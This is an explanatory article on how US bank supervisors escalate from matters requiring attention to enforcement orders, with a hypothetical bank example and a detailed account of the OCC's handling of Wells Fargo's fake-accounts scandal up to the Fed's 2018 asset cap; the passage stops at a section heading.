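# Escalating sanctions in bank supervision, from matters requiring attention to the Wells Fargo asset cap

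## How US bank supervisors escalate from a warning to an order

Bank supervision is the work of government examiners who inspect individual banks, judge how sound they are and press them to fix problems. Regulation is the writing of general rules, whereas supervisors deal with one bank at a time, mostly in private. In the United States, supervisors apply pressure in steps. An examiner may start with a remark that the bank is free to disregard. The next steps are written findings the bank must correct, then agreements its board signs, then public orders a court can enforce. In the most severe step, the government takes the bank away from its owners. Supervisors call moving from a lighter measure to a heavier one escalation, and they do it when the lighter one has failed or would not be enough.

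### Who supervises whom

Every US bank has a federal or state charter, which largely determines which agency supervises it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, which hold federal charters. The Federal Reserve (Fed), the central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks whose deposits it insures. State agencies also examine state-chartered banks. The Fed also supervises bank holding companies, which own most large banks.

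A large banking group therefore usually answers to two federal agencies, and both can act against it. Sanneh (2026), in *Iowa bank holding company cited for inadequate capital*, reported that in July 2026 the Fed ordered TS Banking Group to strengthen capital at two of its banks, one of which was already under an OCC enforcement action. Under a 1999 law, Fed examiners looking at a parent company must rely as far as possible on the work of the bank's own supervisor. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, reminded Fed staff of that duty and added that wanting to examine a bank differently does not justify repeating the examination.

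The OCC's current procedures are in two manuals dated August 27, 2026. *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) covers warnings, and *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026) covers most of the more severe steps. Smaller banks typically receive a report of examination every 12 or 18 months. Large and midsize banks, and some large community banks, are under what the OCC calls continuous supervision. Examiners run a series of targeted examinations through the year, send the bank a supervisory letter after each, and combine the results in an annual report. That report also includes the bank's CAMELS ratings, named for the six things examiners rate: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The scale runs from 1 (best) to 5.

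The letters, reports and ratings are confidential, and the bank must keep them secret too. The OCC forbids banks to reveal a private enforcement action, or a proposed public order that has not yet been signed. Securities law may still require a listed bank to tell its investors something, but the bank must then clear the disclosure under the OCC's rules. The usual argument for secrecy is that depositors who read that examiners doubt a bank may withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can do more damage than the original problem. Secrecy also makes bankers more willing to show examiners their problems. But it prevents investors, depositors and most of Congress from knowing how long a known problem has gone uncorrected.

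### The ladder

| Measure | Who uses it | Does it bind? | Public? | If the bank ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | OCC, FDIC, Fed | No | No | Nothing directly, though the underlying facts can lower a rating |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | OCC, FDIC, Fed | The bank must correct the fault, but no fine attaches to the MRA itself | No | An MRIA at the Fed, or an enforcement action |
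| Matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) | Fed | Same as an MRA, with a shorter deadline | No | An enforcement action |
| Memorandum of understanding (MOU) | OCC, FDIC, Fed | No | No | Strong evidence for a formal action |
| Formal agreement (at the Fed, "written agreement") | OCC, Fed | Yes, but courts do not enforce the OCC's version | Yes | Fines or a cease-and-desist order |
| Consent order | OCC, FDIC, Fed | Yes, in federal court | Yes | Fines, a court case, a harsher order; receivership if the violation is willful |
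| Contested cease-and-desist order | OCC, FDIC, Fed | Yes, in federal court | Yes, usually from the notice of charges on | Same as a consent order |
| Civil money penalty | OCC, FDIC, Fed | Yes, once final | Yes | The agency sues to collect, and the court may not reconsider the amount |
| Removal or ban of an individual | OCC, FDIC, Fed | Yes, on the person | Yes | Up to five years in prison and a $1 million fine |
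| Receivership | OCC or a state supervisor, normally with the FDIC as receiver | Yes | Yes | The old management no longer controls the bank |

The lowest measure is a supervisory observation, a written remark about a weakness. The OCC requires the text to make clear that the bank need not act. The observation goes to executives and only exceptionally to the board. Examiners may not ask for a plan, track what the bank does, or turn an observation into an MRA merely because the bank did nothing about it. The Fed had abolished observations under guidance issued in 2013, and Guynn and Williams brought them back in April 2026.

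An MRA is the ordinary tool of supervision. It is a confidential written finding that the bank must correct a stated deficiency, and since the August 2026 rule OCC and FDIC examiners may issue one only over material financial harm or risk, or a breach of banking law. The OCC requires its examiners to write each MRA in five parts, the "five Cs":

- *Concern*: the one practice or violation at issue. Two concerns mean two MRAs.
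- *Cause*: why it happened and, where possible, who was responsible. If examiners cannot tell, they direct the bank to find out.
- *Consequence*: what inaction could do to the bank or its customers.
- *Corrective action*: what the board and management must achieve, without detailed instructions on how. Examiners may not write "should" or "we recommend", because those words make the work sound optional.
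- *Commitment*: what management promises to do, by when, and who will answer for it. If management has no answer during the examination, it has 30 days from receiving the letter.

Examiners then review progress every quarter, unless a manager approves a different schedule.

Although MRAs are worded as mandatory, no law punishes a bank for leaving one open. The statute on fines covers violations of laws, final orders, conditions an agency has imposed in writing, and written agreements. An MRA is none of these. But the supervisor may take stronger action if the bank does not comply, and one basis for doing so is the bank's ratings. If a bank has a less-than-satisfactory rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity and does not correct the deficiency, its supervisor may deem it to be engaging in an "unsafe or unsound practice", which is the statutory ground for many orders.

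Only the Fed has a more urgent version of the MRA, the matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA). Under the Fed's 2013 guidance, *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings*, examiners use it for significant risks to the bank, significant breaches of law, possible significant harm to consumers, and old criticisms that have become more important because the bank neglected them. In the standard wording, the board "is required to" act on an MRA and "is required to immediately" act on an MRIA. An MRA can become an MRIA if the bank is slow to respond or circumstances change. The FDIC long used a looser term, "supervisory recommendations", until a joint rule with the OCC, issued in August 2026, set one MRA standard for both agencies.

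Enforcement actions are the next level above findings. They are either informal (private and mostly unenforceable) or formal (public and binding). The Fed has two small informal steps that the OCC's manual lacks. Community Banking Connections' *Understanding and Responding to Supervisory Messages* (2024), an article by Fed supervisors for small banks, ranks a letter asking the bank for written commitments lowest, followed by a resolution that the bank's directors vote on and enter in the minutes. The next step is a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which both agencies use. The supervisor drafts it and it looks like a formal order, but it isn't binding. The OCC uses an MOU when a bank has failed to promptly correct an MRA about financial harm, but considers it generally unsuitable for an unsafe or unsound practice or a substantive violation of law. If a board signs an MOU and then neglects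 it, the agency has strong evidence to support a more severe action.

The OCC has two other private tools for specific problems. It can set a higher minimum capital ratio for a single bank, and can follow with a public capital directive if the bank falls short. It can also send a notice of deficiency, for example over serious internal control failures at a large bank, even if those failures might not meet the MRA standard. The bank then generally has 30 days to submit a plan. If it doesn't submit an acceptable plan, or materially fails to carry one out, the OCC must order the correction, which leaves the agency less discretion than it has at most other steps.

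A formal agreement makes the matter public. The board and the agency both sign it, and a breach can lead to fines or a cease-and-desist order. The OCC can ask a federal court to compel compliance with an order, but not with a formal agreement.

### Section 1818: orders, fines and bans

*Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1818* of the U.S. Code (section 1818) gives supervisors the power to issue orders. A supervisor may proceed against a bank that has engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice or has violated a law, a written condition or a written agreement. It may also proceed if it has reasonable cause to believe that the bank is about to do any of these things.

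A cease-and-desist order can require a bank to repair the results of a practice as well as stop it. Under the statute, the order can make the bank repay customers in certain cases, dispose of loans or assets, cancel contracts, or hire qualified managers. It can also "restrict the growth of the institution" and, under a separate paragraph, limit the bank's activities. Neither power depends on the bank being short of capital, which is why the Fed could cap the assets of Wells Fargo, a solvent and profitable bank, in 2018.

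A bank can contest a proposed order in a trial-like process. The agency serves a notice of charges that states the facts and sets a hearing 30 to 60 days later, unless a party asks for another date. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside the executive branch, recommends a decision. The head of the agency makes the final decision within 90 days of telling the parties that the case is ready. An order takes effect 30 days after the agency serves it on the bank. Within those 30 days, the bank can ask a federal court of appeals, the only court that may review the order, to change it or set it aside. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

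If the board consents, most of this process is skipped. A consent order has the same form and legal effect as a cease-and-desist order, apart from the title. But there is no hearing, the order takes effect on the date it specifies, and section 1818 excludes orders "issued with the consent" of the bank from appeal. A bank that fails to appear at its hearing counts as having consented. Consenting can still make sense for the bank, because the OCC typically posts the notice of charges on its website, which keeps the accusations public throughout a contested case, and the same agency continues to examine the bank and set its ratings. A bank that negotiates can also influence the order's wording.

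If waiting for a hearing would be dangerous, the agency can issue a temporary order along with the charges or after them. It must first find that the practice is likely to cause insolvency, drain assets or earnings, weaken the bank or otherwise harm depositors' interests before the case ends. The order takes effect as soon as the bank is served, and the bank then has ten days to ask a district court to block it.

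Civil money penalties come in three tiers, each counted per day that a violation continues. The figures in the statute, before adjustment for inflation, are:

- up to $5,000 for violating a law, an order, a written condition or a written agreement;
- up to $25,000 if the violation is also part of a pattern, causes more than minimal loss or brings the offender a gain, with reckless unsafe practices and breaches of fiduciary duty included on the same terms;
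- for knowing misconduct that knowingly or recklessly causes a substantial loss or gain, up to $1 million or 1 percent of the bank's total assets, whichever is *less*.

Under the last clause, every bank with more than $100 million in assets faces the same daily ceiling, because 1 percent of assets reaches $1 million at that size. A bank that size is tiny. For a bank with $2 trillion in assets, a full year at the maximum for one violation comes to $365 million, less than 0.02 percent of its assets. Penalties for several violations can add up, and adjustments for inflation have raised the amounts, but unlike the effect of a limit on growth, the maximum penalty does not increase with the size of the bank.

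Supervisors can also act against people. To remove a director, officer or employee, or to ban one from banking, the agency needs three findings: misconduct (such as a violation, an unsafe practice or a breach of duty), an effect (loss to the bank, possible harm to depositors or gain to the person), and either personal dishonesty or willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The third is the hardest to prove against a senior executive who was merely inattentive. A ban covers every insured bank. Even if the person resigns, the agency can bring a case for up to six years afterward. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced actions of this kind on September 18, 2026, against former employees of Northstar Bank, Regions Bank and an American Express company, including a ban by consent.

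The most severe step is receivership, in which the government takes control of the bank and winds it up or sells it. The OCC can close a national bank on several grounds, including a willful violation of a final cease-and-desist order. State supervisors can close the banks they charter. Separately, the FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance under section 1818 after notice and a hearing.

### The automatic track: prompt corrective action

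The measures described so far depend on someone deciding to act. In 1991 Congress added a second track that depends mainly on a bank's capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors do. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o* sorts insured banks into five categories by how much capital they have, and tightens restrictions as a bank drops from one category to the next.

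A bank that falls below the required minimum on any capital measure is *undercapitalized* and automatically faces several requirements. It generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets. The bank may not let its average total assets grow from one quarter to the next unless the supervisor has accepted the plan, the growth fits the plan and the capital ratio is rising fast enough. It also needs permission to buy companies, open branches or enter new lines of business.

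When a bank is *significantly undercapitalized*, the supervisor must impose at least one measure from a list that includes forced recapitalization, a cut in total assets and the dismissal of directors. The bank also needs the supervisor's written approval to pay bonuses to senior executives. A bank becomes *critically undercapitalized* when its tangible equity falls to a threshold set by regulators, which must be at least 2 percent of total assets. The supervisor then has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, or to agree a better course with the FDIC and document why it is better. The alternative lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor renews it. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it fell that low, it goes into receivership. The only exception is for a bank that meets several financial tests and that the heads of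 the supervisory agency and the FDIC both certify as viable.

The weakness of this track is that it is triggered by low capital, and a bank can be badly run for years before losses reduce its capital. The statute lets supervisors treat a bank in an unsafe or unsound condition as worse than its capital suggests, but only by about one category. A well-capitalized bank can drop to "adequately capitalized", where the automatic growth limit does not yet apply. In March 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that Congress consider triggers tied to unsafe practices themselves, so that supervisors would have to act forcefully before capital suffers, according to regreport.info (2024).

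### One deficiency from MRA to order

Larkfield is a hypothetical national bank with $60 billion in assets, and the OCC supervises it continuously. It lends to finance companies and accepts bundles of car loans as security. Nobody at Larkfield checks whether a borrower has pledged the same bundle to a second lender.

On January 11, 2027, OCC examiners begin a targeted examination of this lending, and on February 26 they send the board a supervisory letter with one MRA. The concern is the missing check, and the cause is a credit department that grew more slowly than the loan book. The consequence could be large losses if a borrower fails and another bank claims the same cars. The corrective action is a working check on all such loans. Management has until March 28 to commit to this action, and it promises to finish by September 30, with the chief credit officer responsible. In June, the examiners'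 quarterly review finds the work on schedule.

By September 30 the check covers only a third of the loans, so the OCC records the MRA as past due. The next step would normally be an MOU, but examiners return on October 4 and find that one borrower did pledge its loans twice and has collapsed. Larkfield loses $350 million, more than half a year's profit. Because a practice contrary to prudent banking has now materially harmed the bank, it counts as an unsafe or unsound practice, and the OCC goes straight to an order.

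Here the OCC aims to present the proposed action to the bank within 180 days of the start of the examination that showed the need for it. For Larkfield, that means by April 1, 2028. The OCC sends the supervisory letter on December 3, 2027, makes its final decision on February 1, 2028, and delivers a proposed consent order on February 25, day 144. The order requires the full check and bars new loans of this type until the check works.

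The board has 30 days to sign the order and does so on March 20. The order becomes public that day, so depositors and shareholders learn of the fault almost thirteen months after the board did. The MRA's status changes to "escalated". If the board had refused to sign, the OCC would have prepared a notice of charges. A notice served on April 10 would have set a hearing between May 10 and June 9.

The order calls for an action plan, which Larkfield submits on May 19. The OCC should generally answer within 30 days, and on June 16 it tells the bank it has no objection. Examiners must then first check compliance within 90 days, by September 14, 2028, and after that they check at least once in each supervisory cycle. Without an action plan, the deadline for the first check would have been July 18, 120 days after the signing.

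Validation means checking whether a correction exists and works. Larkfield's internal audit department has a satisfactory rating and has already tested the new check, so the examiners must rely substantially on its work. By April 2029 each article of the order is "in compliance" except for one late progress report. This is enough for the OCC to end the action, because it requires "substantial compliance", which means that the bank has met the essential requirements and only minor, isolated ones remain. The OCC publishes the termination. The Fed does the same with its own actions, and announced in September 2026 that it had lifted a cease-and-desist order from United Texas Bank (Federal Reserve, 2026).

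In this story, Larkfield's finding is closed sooner than it might have been a few years earlier. Examiners at the OCC and the Fed used to be able to keep a finding open to see whether a correction lasted. The OCC now forbids this for MRAs, and Guynn and Williams forbid it at the Fed for both findings and enforcement actions. If the fault returns, the supervisor must issue a new finding or take stronger action. Banks had reason to complain about delays. Campbell (2026), in *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*, reported that an inspector general had found Fed staff taking "several months" to update their records after banks had resolved an issue. But a fix that satisfies the bank's own auditors in its first quarter may not survive a change of management, and under the new rules the supervisor would learn this only after closing the finding.

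### Escalation is usual, not required

Larkfield skipped the memorandum of understanding (MOU), which the law allowed. The general policy of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) is to give a bank the chance to fix a problem before each heavier step, and to use the least intervention reasonably necessary. The OCC considers whether managers are willing and able to correct the problem, and it moves faster against large or complex banks. But it reserves the right to take any legally supportable action at any time, and it warns that a gradual approach may be wrong when a bank could fail. The OCC's manual gives banks no enforceable rights, so a bank cannot defeat an order by arguing that the OCC skipped a step.

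Supervisors may also choose not to escalate. Apart from the capital triggers and a few special cases, such as certain failures in controls against money laundering, section 1818 permits an agency to act but does not require it to, so examiners have no legal duty to go further when a bank misses one MRA deadline and then another. In its August 2026 revision, the OCC also deleted an appendix on "Actions Against Banks With Persistent Weaknesses" (OCC, 2026).

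Internal procedures could prompt supervisors to escalate where the statute does not, but they have often been vague. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Fed often gave its examiners no clear or specific instructions on when to escalate a minor concern to an enforcement action, and that this may have delayed such actions. GAO reported in November 2024 that the FDIC had no central system for tracking findings across banks, which made it harder for the agency to notice the same risk emerging at several of them.

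## Wells Fargo, 2009 to 2016: warnings without escalation

By the end of 2009, OCC examiners knew that hundreds of Wells Fargo employees had reported cheating in the bank's branches. The OCC issued its first public order about the cheating in September 2016. Two official post-mortems cover the years between. Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, ordered the agency's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) after the scandal broke. The Treasury's inspector general produced *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020).

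### Sales goals and fake accounts

From 1998 Wells Fargo put growing weight on "cross-selling", selling more products to existing customers. A campaign called "Going for Gr-Eight" aimed for eight products per household, and by the second quarter of 2010 the bank had reached 6.06. Managers judged everyone from tellers to regional executives partly by the number of products sold, and branch employees earned incentive pay for sales. By about 2010, people in various parts of the branch division thought the targets were far too high to meet with products that customers wanted, and managers responded with more pressure. The bank later admitted both in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a 2020 settlement.

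Some employees talked customers into accounts they had no use for. Others opened accounts without asking. They forged signatures, created PINs for debit cards nobody had requested, and changed customers' phone numbers or email addresses so that the customers wouldn't find out. An employee often got credit for a new account only once there was money in it, so employees moved the minimum sum out of the customer's real account, which they called "simulated funding". The customer could then overdraw the real account and pay a fee without knowing why. People inside the bank called all of these practices "gaming".

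The sales misconduct went on from 2002 to 2016. The bank's own analysis found roughly 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card accounts that customers may not have authorized, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million* (2016). A year later the bank raised its estimate to 3.5 million accounts, according to *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the House Financial Services Committee's majority staff. The bank fired 5,300 employees over falsified records and other ethics violations, according to Fortune (2023). One of the bank's own investigators had written of "this growing plague" in 2004, and another wrote in 2005 that the problem was "spiraling out of control".

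### 2009 to 2012: an MRA that kept slipping

In December 2009 an OCC examiner read a Wells Fargo report on EthicsLine, the bank's internal hotline for reporting misconduct. The report listed 521 complaints about sales integrity in the first three quarters of the year. By the end of the fourth quarter the total was 667, and 242 employees had resigned or lost their jobs over gaming.

On January 13, 2010, examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch division, about the complaints, which by then numbered about 700. Tolstedt replied that the number was high because the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated. She added that incentive pay in the branches could not exceed 10 to 20 percent of an employee's cash compensation. Her explanation for the number could have been right, since an unused hotline can be a worse sign than a busy one. Examiners could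 have checked it by tracing some of the complaints to the customers' accounts, but the OCC's reviewers found no evidence that anyone did this or asked the bank for an analysis.

On March 22, 2010, after an examination that began in July 2009, the OCC issued an MRA requiring the bank to build a single system for handling complaints across all its businesses. Such a system might well have exposed the fake accounts, but the MRA was poorly drafted. The OCC did not address it to the board, identify a root cause, or say who was responsible for the correction. The bank responded with a central complaint process that left out whistleblowers' reports.

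The correction was due on April 18, 2011. OCC managers canceled a follow-up examination, although examiners looked at the complaint process during another examination that February and saw progress. According to Treasury OIG, the OCC then extended the deadline three times, to July 2012, April 2013 and January 2014. Press accounts such as American Banker's mention only two extensions, but the OIG gives the dates of all three. The OCC closed the MRA in October 2013.

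The OCC's reviewers wrote that the MRA was closed "without being fully corrected". Treasury OIG recorded that the OCC closed it because the bank had completed the most significant requirements as originally written. Both accounts can be true, because the OCC had raised its expectations since 2010 and moved the unfinished work into a broader MRA on risk management. That MRA gave the bank until January 2016 to make a correction first due in 2011, an extension of almost five years, and no one at the OCC had to defend a decision not to escalate.

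Meanwhile, an OCC summary from June 2010 listed 707 open cases about sales quality and incentive gaming. That September, examiners wrote that they knew of "no assessment of the risks and controls" attached to the eight-product goal, but they did not require the bank to make one. When they reviewed the hotline in 2010, they sampled 14 cases of all kinds and judged the bank's handling satisfactory.

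The OCC planned to look at the incentives themselves in fiscal 2011, through a 66-day review of pay below the executive level. Managers cut this to a 20-day review of how the bank's internal auditors covered pay, and the resulting letter contained no conclusions about pay. Examiners also dropped a planned review of whistleblower processes in 2011, saying they had reviewed them the year before.

### 2013 and 2014: the newspaper reports

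In 2013 the OCC examined whether the branch division complied with the law against unfair or deceptive practices. This was the closest it had come to examining the actual misconduct. Examiners planned to review cross-selling and incentive pay and to test individual complaints. But they were short of staff and found the pay program complicated, so they settled for a "high-level" review that relied on a PowerPoint presentation from the bank. They tested no employee allegations and, because the bank was slow to hand over its case notes, no customer complaints.

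While that work was under way, in the summer of 2013, one of the bank's own monitoring teams produced a report of account activity that looked like simulated funding. The bank investigated in two rounds that autumn, dismissing 35 employees after the first and 21 after the second. On October 3 and December 21, the *Los Angeles Times* published articles about forged signatures, unwanted accounts and extreme pressure to sell. The first reported that the bank had fired about 30 employees in the Los Angeles area.

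In January 2014 the OCC sent the bank its examination results. Examiners had found nothing in the pay program that would encourage aggressive selling. That same month they met Tolstedt and the bank's risk managers to discuss the December article, and the bank told them of 30 dismissals. The bank's wider investigation ended later in 2014 with 230 departures, a figure the OCC learned only in May 2015. Even that figure was misleading if, as the OCC alleged in charges it brought in 2020, the branch division had been firing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales misconduct.

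The examiners responded to the articles by adding a review of sales practices to their program for fiscal 2015, but they left the 2014 program unchanged. They also issued further MRAs in 2014. In one, they told the bank to build a program for managing the risk of unfair or deceptive practices. That finding came from a review begun in November 2011, more than two years earlier. In another, they told the bank to make executives' pay reflect serious failures of risk management. These demands were sensible, but a bank can spend years building a program that satisfies examiners while its branch employees continue to forge signatures.

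The Fed had gone a step further with the parent company. On November 5, 2013, the two signed a confidential memorandum of understanding on weak risk management across the group. According to staff of the House Financial Services Committee, the bank had 60 days to submit a plan. The Fed rejected the first version in March 2014 and accepted a later one that December. A year after that, Fed staff told the chief executive in a confidential letter that sales practices were among several failures pointing to flaws in culture and organization "that further documentation cannot solve".

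### 2015 and 2016: from MRAs to orders

The OCC finally examined Wells Fargo's oversight of branch sales in February 2015. On April 3 it issued an MRA because the branch division had no formal framework for overseeing sales practices. In the same examination, the OCC judged the bank's handling of complaints satisfactory, even though it still had an open MRA on that subject. The examiner who reviewed complaint handling had mainly written down the bank's planned changes and asked managers about them in a meeting.

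On May 4, 2015, the City of Los Angeles sued Wells Fargo over unauthorized accounts. OCC examiners began a review of sales practices across the whole bank immediately, and on June 26 they issued five more MRAs. According to testimony that Curry (2016), in *Testimony of Thomas J. Curry*, gave to the Senate, these covered:

- the "inappropriate tone at the top", including a lack of controls to match the emphasis on sales;
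- the lack of a program to oversee sales practices across the bank;
- the handling of customer complaints, five years after the first MRA about it;
- weak oversight and testing of sales in the branches;
- the failure of the bank's internal auditors to notice any of this.

The OCC also told the bank to repair the harm to customers and hire outside consultants. In July it sent the bank a notice of deficiency over compliance with the OCC's risk-management standards for large banks. The OCC had addressed the April letter to Tolstedt and the June letter to the chief executive, John Stumpf, although its policy required MRAs to go to the board or a board committee.

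Another fourteen months passed before the order. The consultants delivered findings in October 2015, February 2016 and May 2016, and on July 18, 2016, the OCC told the bank that it had engaged in unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC now aims to present a proposed order within 180 days of the start of an examination. Under that target, Wells Fargo would have received one by about the beginning of November 2015. Some of the delay led to better evidence of the harm, but by June 2015 the examiners had already recorded most of the faults later cited in the order.

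On September 8, 2016, Wells Fargo settled for $185 million, of which $100 million went to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles, and $35 million to the OCC. In its *Consent Order* (2016), the OCC found reckless practices that formed a pattern and unjustly enriched the bank. These findings fit the middle tier of fines under section 1818. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied them.

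The order required the bank to reimburse customers, hire an independent consultant to find the root cause, and assess the risks of any new sales incentive before introducing it. Article VI gave the bank 90 days to submit policies for tracking and managing complaints. The March 2010 MRA had covered the same subject, but a federal court could enforce this order. The Fed did not issue its own order, which capped the bank's assets, until February 2018.

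### Why the warnings stayed warnings

Examiners' trust in Wells Fargo was a major reason the OCC did not escalate its warnings. Examiners told Treasury OIG that the bank had a solid reputation and that its managers' explanations for the rise in complaints had seemed "reasonable and unrehearsed". They also said that the press often criticizes banks without having all the facts, and that the OCC rarely changes its plans in response.

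Trust would have mattered less if examiners had tested what they were told. The OCC's reviewers concluded that the team had focused on whether the bank had a process for complaints and paid too little attention to the complaints themselves. The bank admitted in its settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice that millions of customer accounts listed a Wells Fargo email address as the customer's own, carried a generic wrong phone number, or used the address of a branch or an employee. Millions more had received exactly the minimum opening amount from another account and then had no further activity. A search of the bank's account data could have turned up both patterns without anyone confessing, and the bank's monitoring team found signs of simulated funding that way in 2013.

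The OCC also kept poor records of whistleblower cases. Between March 2012 and September 2016, its customer assistance unit forwarded 14 cases about sales practices, and for eight of them the reviewers found no documents in the supervision department's filing system. Three systems held whistleblower cases, and none recorded the outcome of every case. The reviewers also couldn't find the papers for the 14 hotline cases that examiners had sampled in 2010. An examiner who joined the team in 2014 would have had trouble seeing that the same complaint had been coming in for years.

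Wells Fargo also misled the OCC. The bank admitted that information the OCC received during the examinations of February and May 2015 minimized both the pressure to sell and the extent of the misconduct. Tolstedt helped prepare a memo for the OCC that May. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination*, the memo left out how many employees had resigned or lost their jobs over sales misconduct and how little the bank investigated. As of July 2014, the branch division looked into only the most extreme 0.01 to 0.05 percent of employees whose activity had raised a red flag. Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstruction in 2023 and received three years' probation, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Wells Fargo Executive Avoids Prison Over Accounts Scandal* (2023) reported.

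Deception only partly explains the OCC's failure to act. The obstruction that the bank and Tolstedt admitted took place in 2015, after five years in which the OCC had read the hotline figures and not acted on them. It also didn't stop the examiners from issuing the five MRAs the month after the memo. According to the plea, Tolstedt had known about the misconduct since at least 2004 when she gave her reassuring answer in January 2010, but examiners should expect a division head to present bad numbers favorably.

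The account the examiners gave Treasury OIG deserves some weight. The OCC assigns staff to the areas of highest risk, and branch sales did not rank among them by its usual measures, because banks don't fail over deposit accounts. Thirty dismissals looked trivial at a bank with about 200,000 employees. After the financial crisis, the team was busy with two orders, one on money laundering controls at Wachovia, which Wells Fargo had bought in 2008, and one on mortgage servicing and foreclosures. The examiner in charge canceled examinations to staff that work. The compliance team was short-staffed. The OCC fixed its program 6 to 18 months ahead, and senior managers had to approve any change.

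Treasury OIG accepted only part of this explanation. Under the OCC's handbook, examiners were expected to update their plans during the year as risks changed and to do some basic testing even in low-risk areas. Lack of staff is a fair explanation for a postponed examination but a weaker one for the complaint MRA, where examiners had a written finding and a missed deadline and chose to extend the deadline.

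The point about risk is more persuasive. In 2016 the CFPB expected refunds of customers' fees to total at least $2.5 million, and Wells Fargo (2016) put the cost of compensating customers at $5 million. Both amounts are tiny for a bank of that size. A supervisor who ranks problems by how much money a bank could lose would have put fake accounts near the bottom, and might do so again.

### What the OCC changed

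The OCC's reviewers drew nine lessons. One was to follow each concern through to an effective correction instead of folding it into a broader finding, which is what the agency had done with the complaint MRA. On January 17, 2018, a group of senators complained to the new comptroller, Joseph Otting, that the OCC had not implemented the recommendations, in a letter reproduced by Vote Smart as *Letter to the Hon. Joseph Otting, Comptroller of the Currency* (2018). Otting answered eight days later that the charge was "completely inaccurate", as quoted in Banking Exchange's *OCC fires back at Senate critics*. The OCC later told Treasury OIG that it had finished all nine by June 2018, so some of the work was probably still unfinished during the exchange.

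Examiners of large banks must now analyze complaints and whistleblower cases at least once a year. Since May 2017 a single office has recorded and tracked whistleblower reports, and OCC staff have 30 days to close each case. When managers cancel or postpone an examination, the OCC reviews that decision in the next round of planning. It also trained its staff on MRAs and improved the tools for tracking them.

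Treasury OIG checked documents for only two of the nine changes, those on complaints and whistleblowers, and relied on the OCC's description of the other seven. The OCC also told the auditors that it had introduced "risk escalation processes", but their report mentions no deadline after which an uncorrected MRA must become an order.

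## The 2018 order that capped Wells Fargo's assets

On February 2, 2018, the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could grow again once it had improved its governance and risk management to the Fed's satisfaction. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2018) called the action unprecedented.

The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* is fourteen pages long. About one page covers the asset cap, and most of the rest describes what the company's directors and managers had to fix.

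### The findings and the legal basis

The order binds Wells Fargo & Company, the holding company that owns the bank, whereas the OCC and the CFPB had directed their 2016 orders at the bank. Only the Fed may issue a cease-and-desist order against a bank holding company, under a paragraph of section 1818 that the Fed reprints in *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*. The Fed can restrict growth to correct conditions that a violation or an unsafe practice has caused, so it needed to connect the company's growth to its misconduct.

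In the order's opening clauses, the Fed said the company had pursued a strategy that "emphasized sales and growth" without ensuring that senior managers built a risk management framework to match its size and complexity, which led to weak compliance practices. If growth had outpaced the controls, it was reasonable to limit growth until the controls caught up. The Fed added that it had previously identified deficiencies in risk management that the company "has yet to correct fully". A confidential memorandum of understanding had also addressed weak risk management in November 2013, more than four years before the public order.

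In other, milder clauses, the Fed credits the company with reviewing its own governance, reporting problems and cooperating with the Fed. Because the company consented to the order, none of these clauses is a proven finding, and no court decided in this case whether a supervisor may cap a solvent company's assets over bad governance.

### Two plans, two reviews and a threat

The order first required the directors to use the parent company's resources to support the bank, including by taking steps to make it comply with the 2016 orders from the OCC and the CFPB. It then gave the company 60 days, until April 3, 2018, to submit two written plans to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which oversaw the company.

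In one plan, the directors had to explain how they would hold senior managers accountable, keep the company's strategy within the risks it could manage, and make pay and promotion reflect violations of law or policy. They also had to ensure that compliance staff were independent of the businesses they checked and had their own reporting line to the board. The other plan covered compliance and operational risk, the latter being the risk of loss from failed processes, systems or people. It had to provide for tests of whether each business followed the law, better warning indicators, forecasts of operational losses under stress, and a review of how the company compensated customers it had harmed.

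Both plans had to set a deadline for each component. Once the San Francisco Fed approved a plan, the company had ten days to adopt it and could not change it without permission. The board had to report progress every quarter.

Outside experts would then review the work twice. The first review, due by September 30, 2018, would cover the improvements the company had made under the plans. The second would assess whether the changes worked and would last, once they had become part of ordinary operations. The company chose and hired the experts, which can lead to lenient reports, but the San Francisco Fed could reject the experts or their proposed scope of work and order more reviews if it was not satisfied with the results.

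The initial review was due 180 days after the plans. In that time the Fed had to judge the plans, a company with about 263,000 employees had to carry them out, and outsiders had to examine the result. This work wasn't finished in time. Wells Fargo's *Exhibit 13*, the annual report for 2018, reports that the company was still working the Fed's feedback into its plans and expected to stay under the cap through the end of 2019. The order let the San Francisco Fed extend any deadline.

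Under the order, the Board of Governors, the Fed's governing body in Washington, "may impose additional restrictions or limits" if progress was poor. The order did not require the Board to do so, and it named no date or particular restriction, so the bank could not know how long it could stall before the Fed imposed something worse.

### The formula

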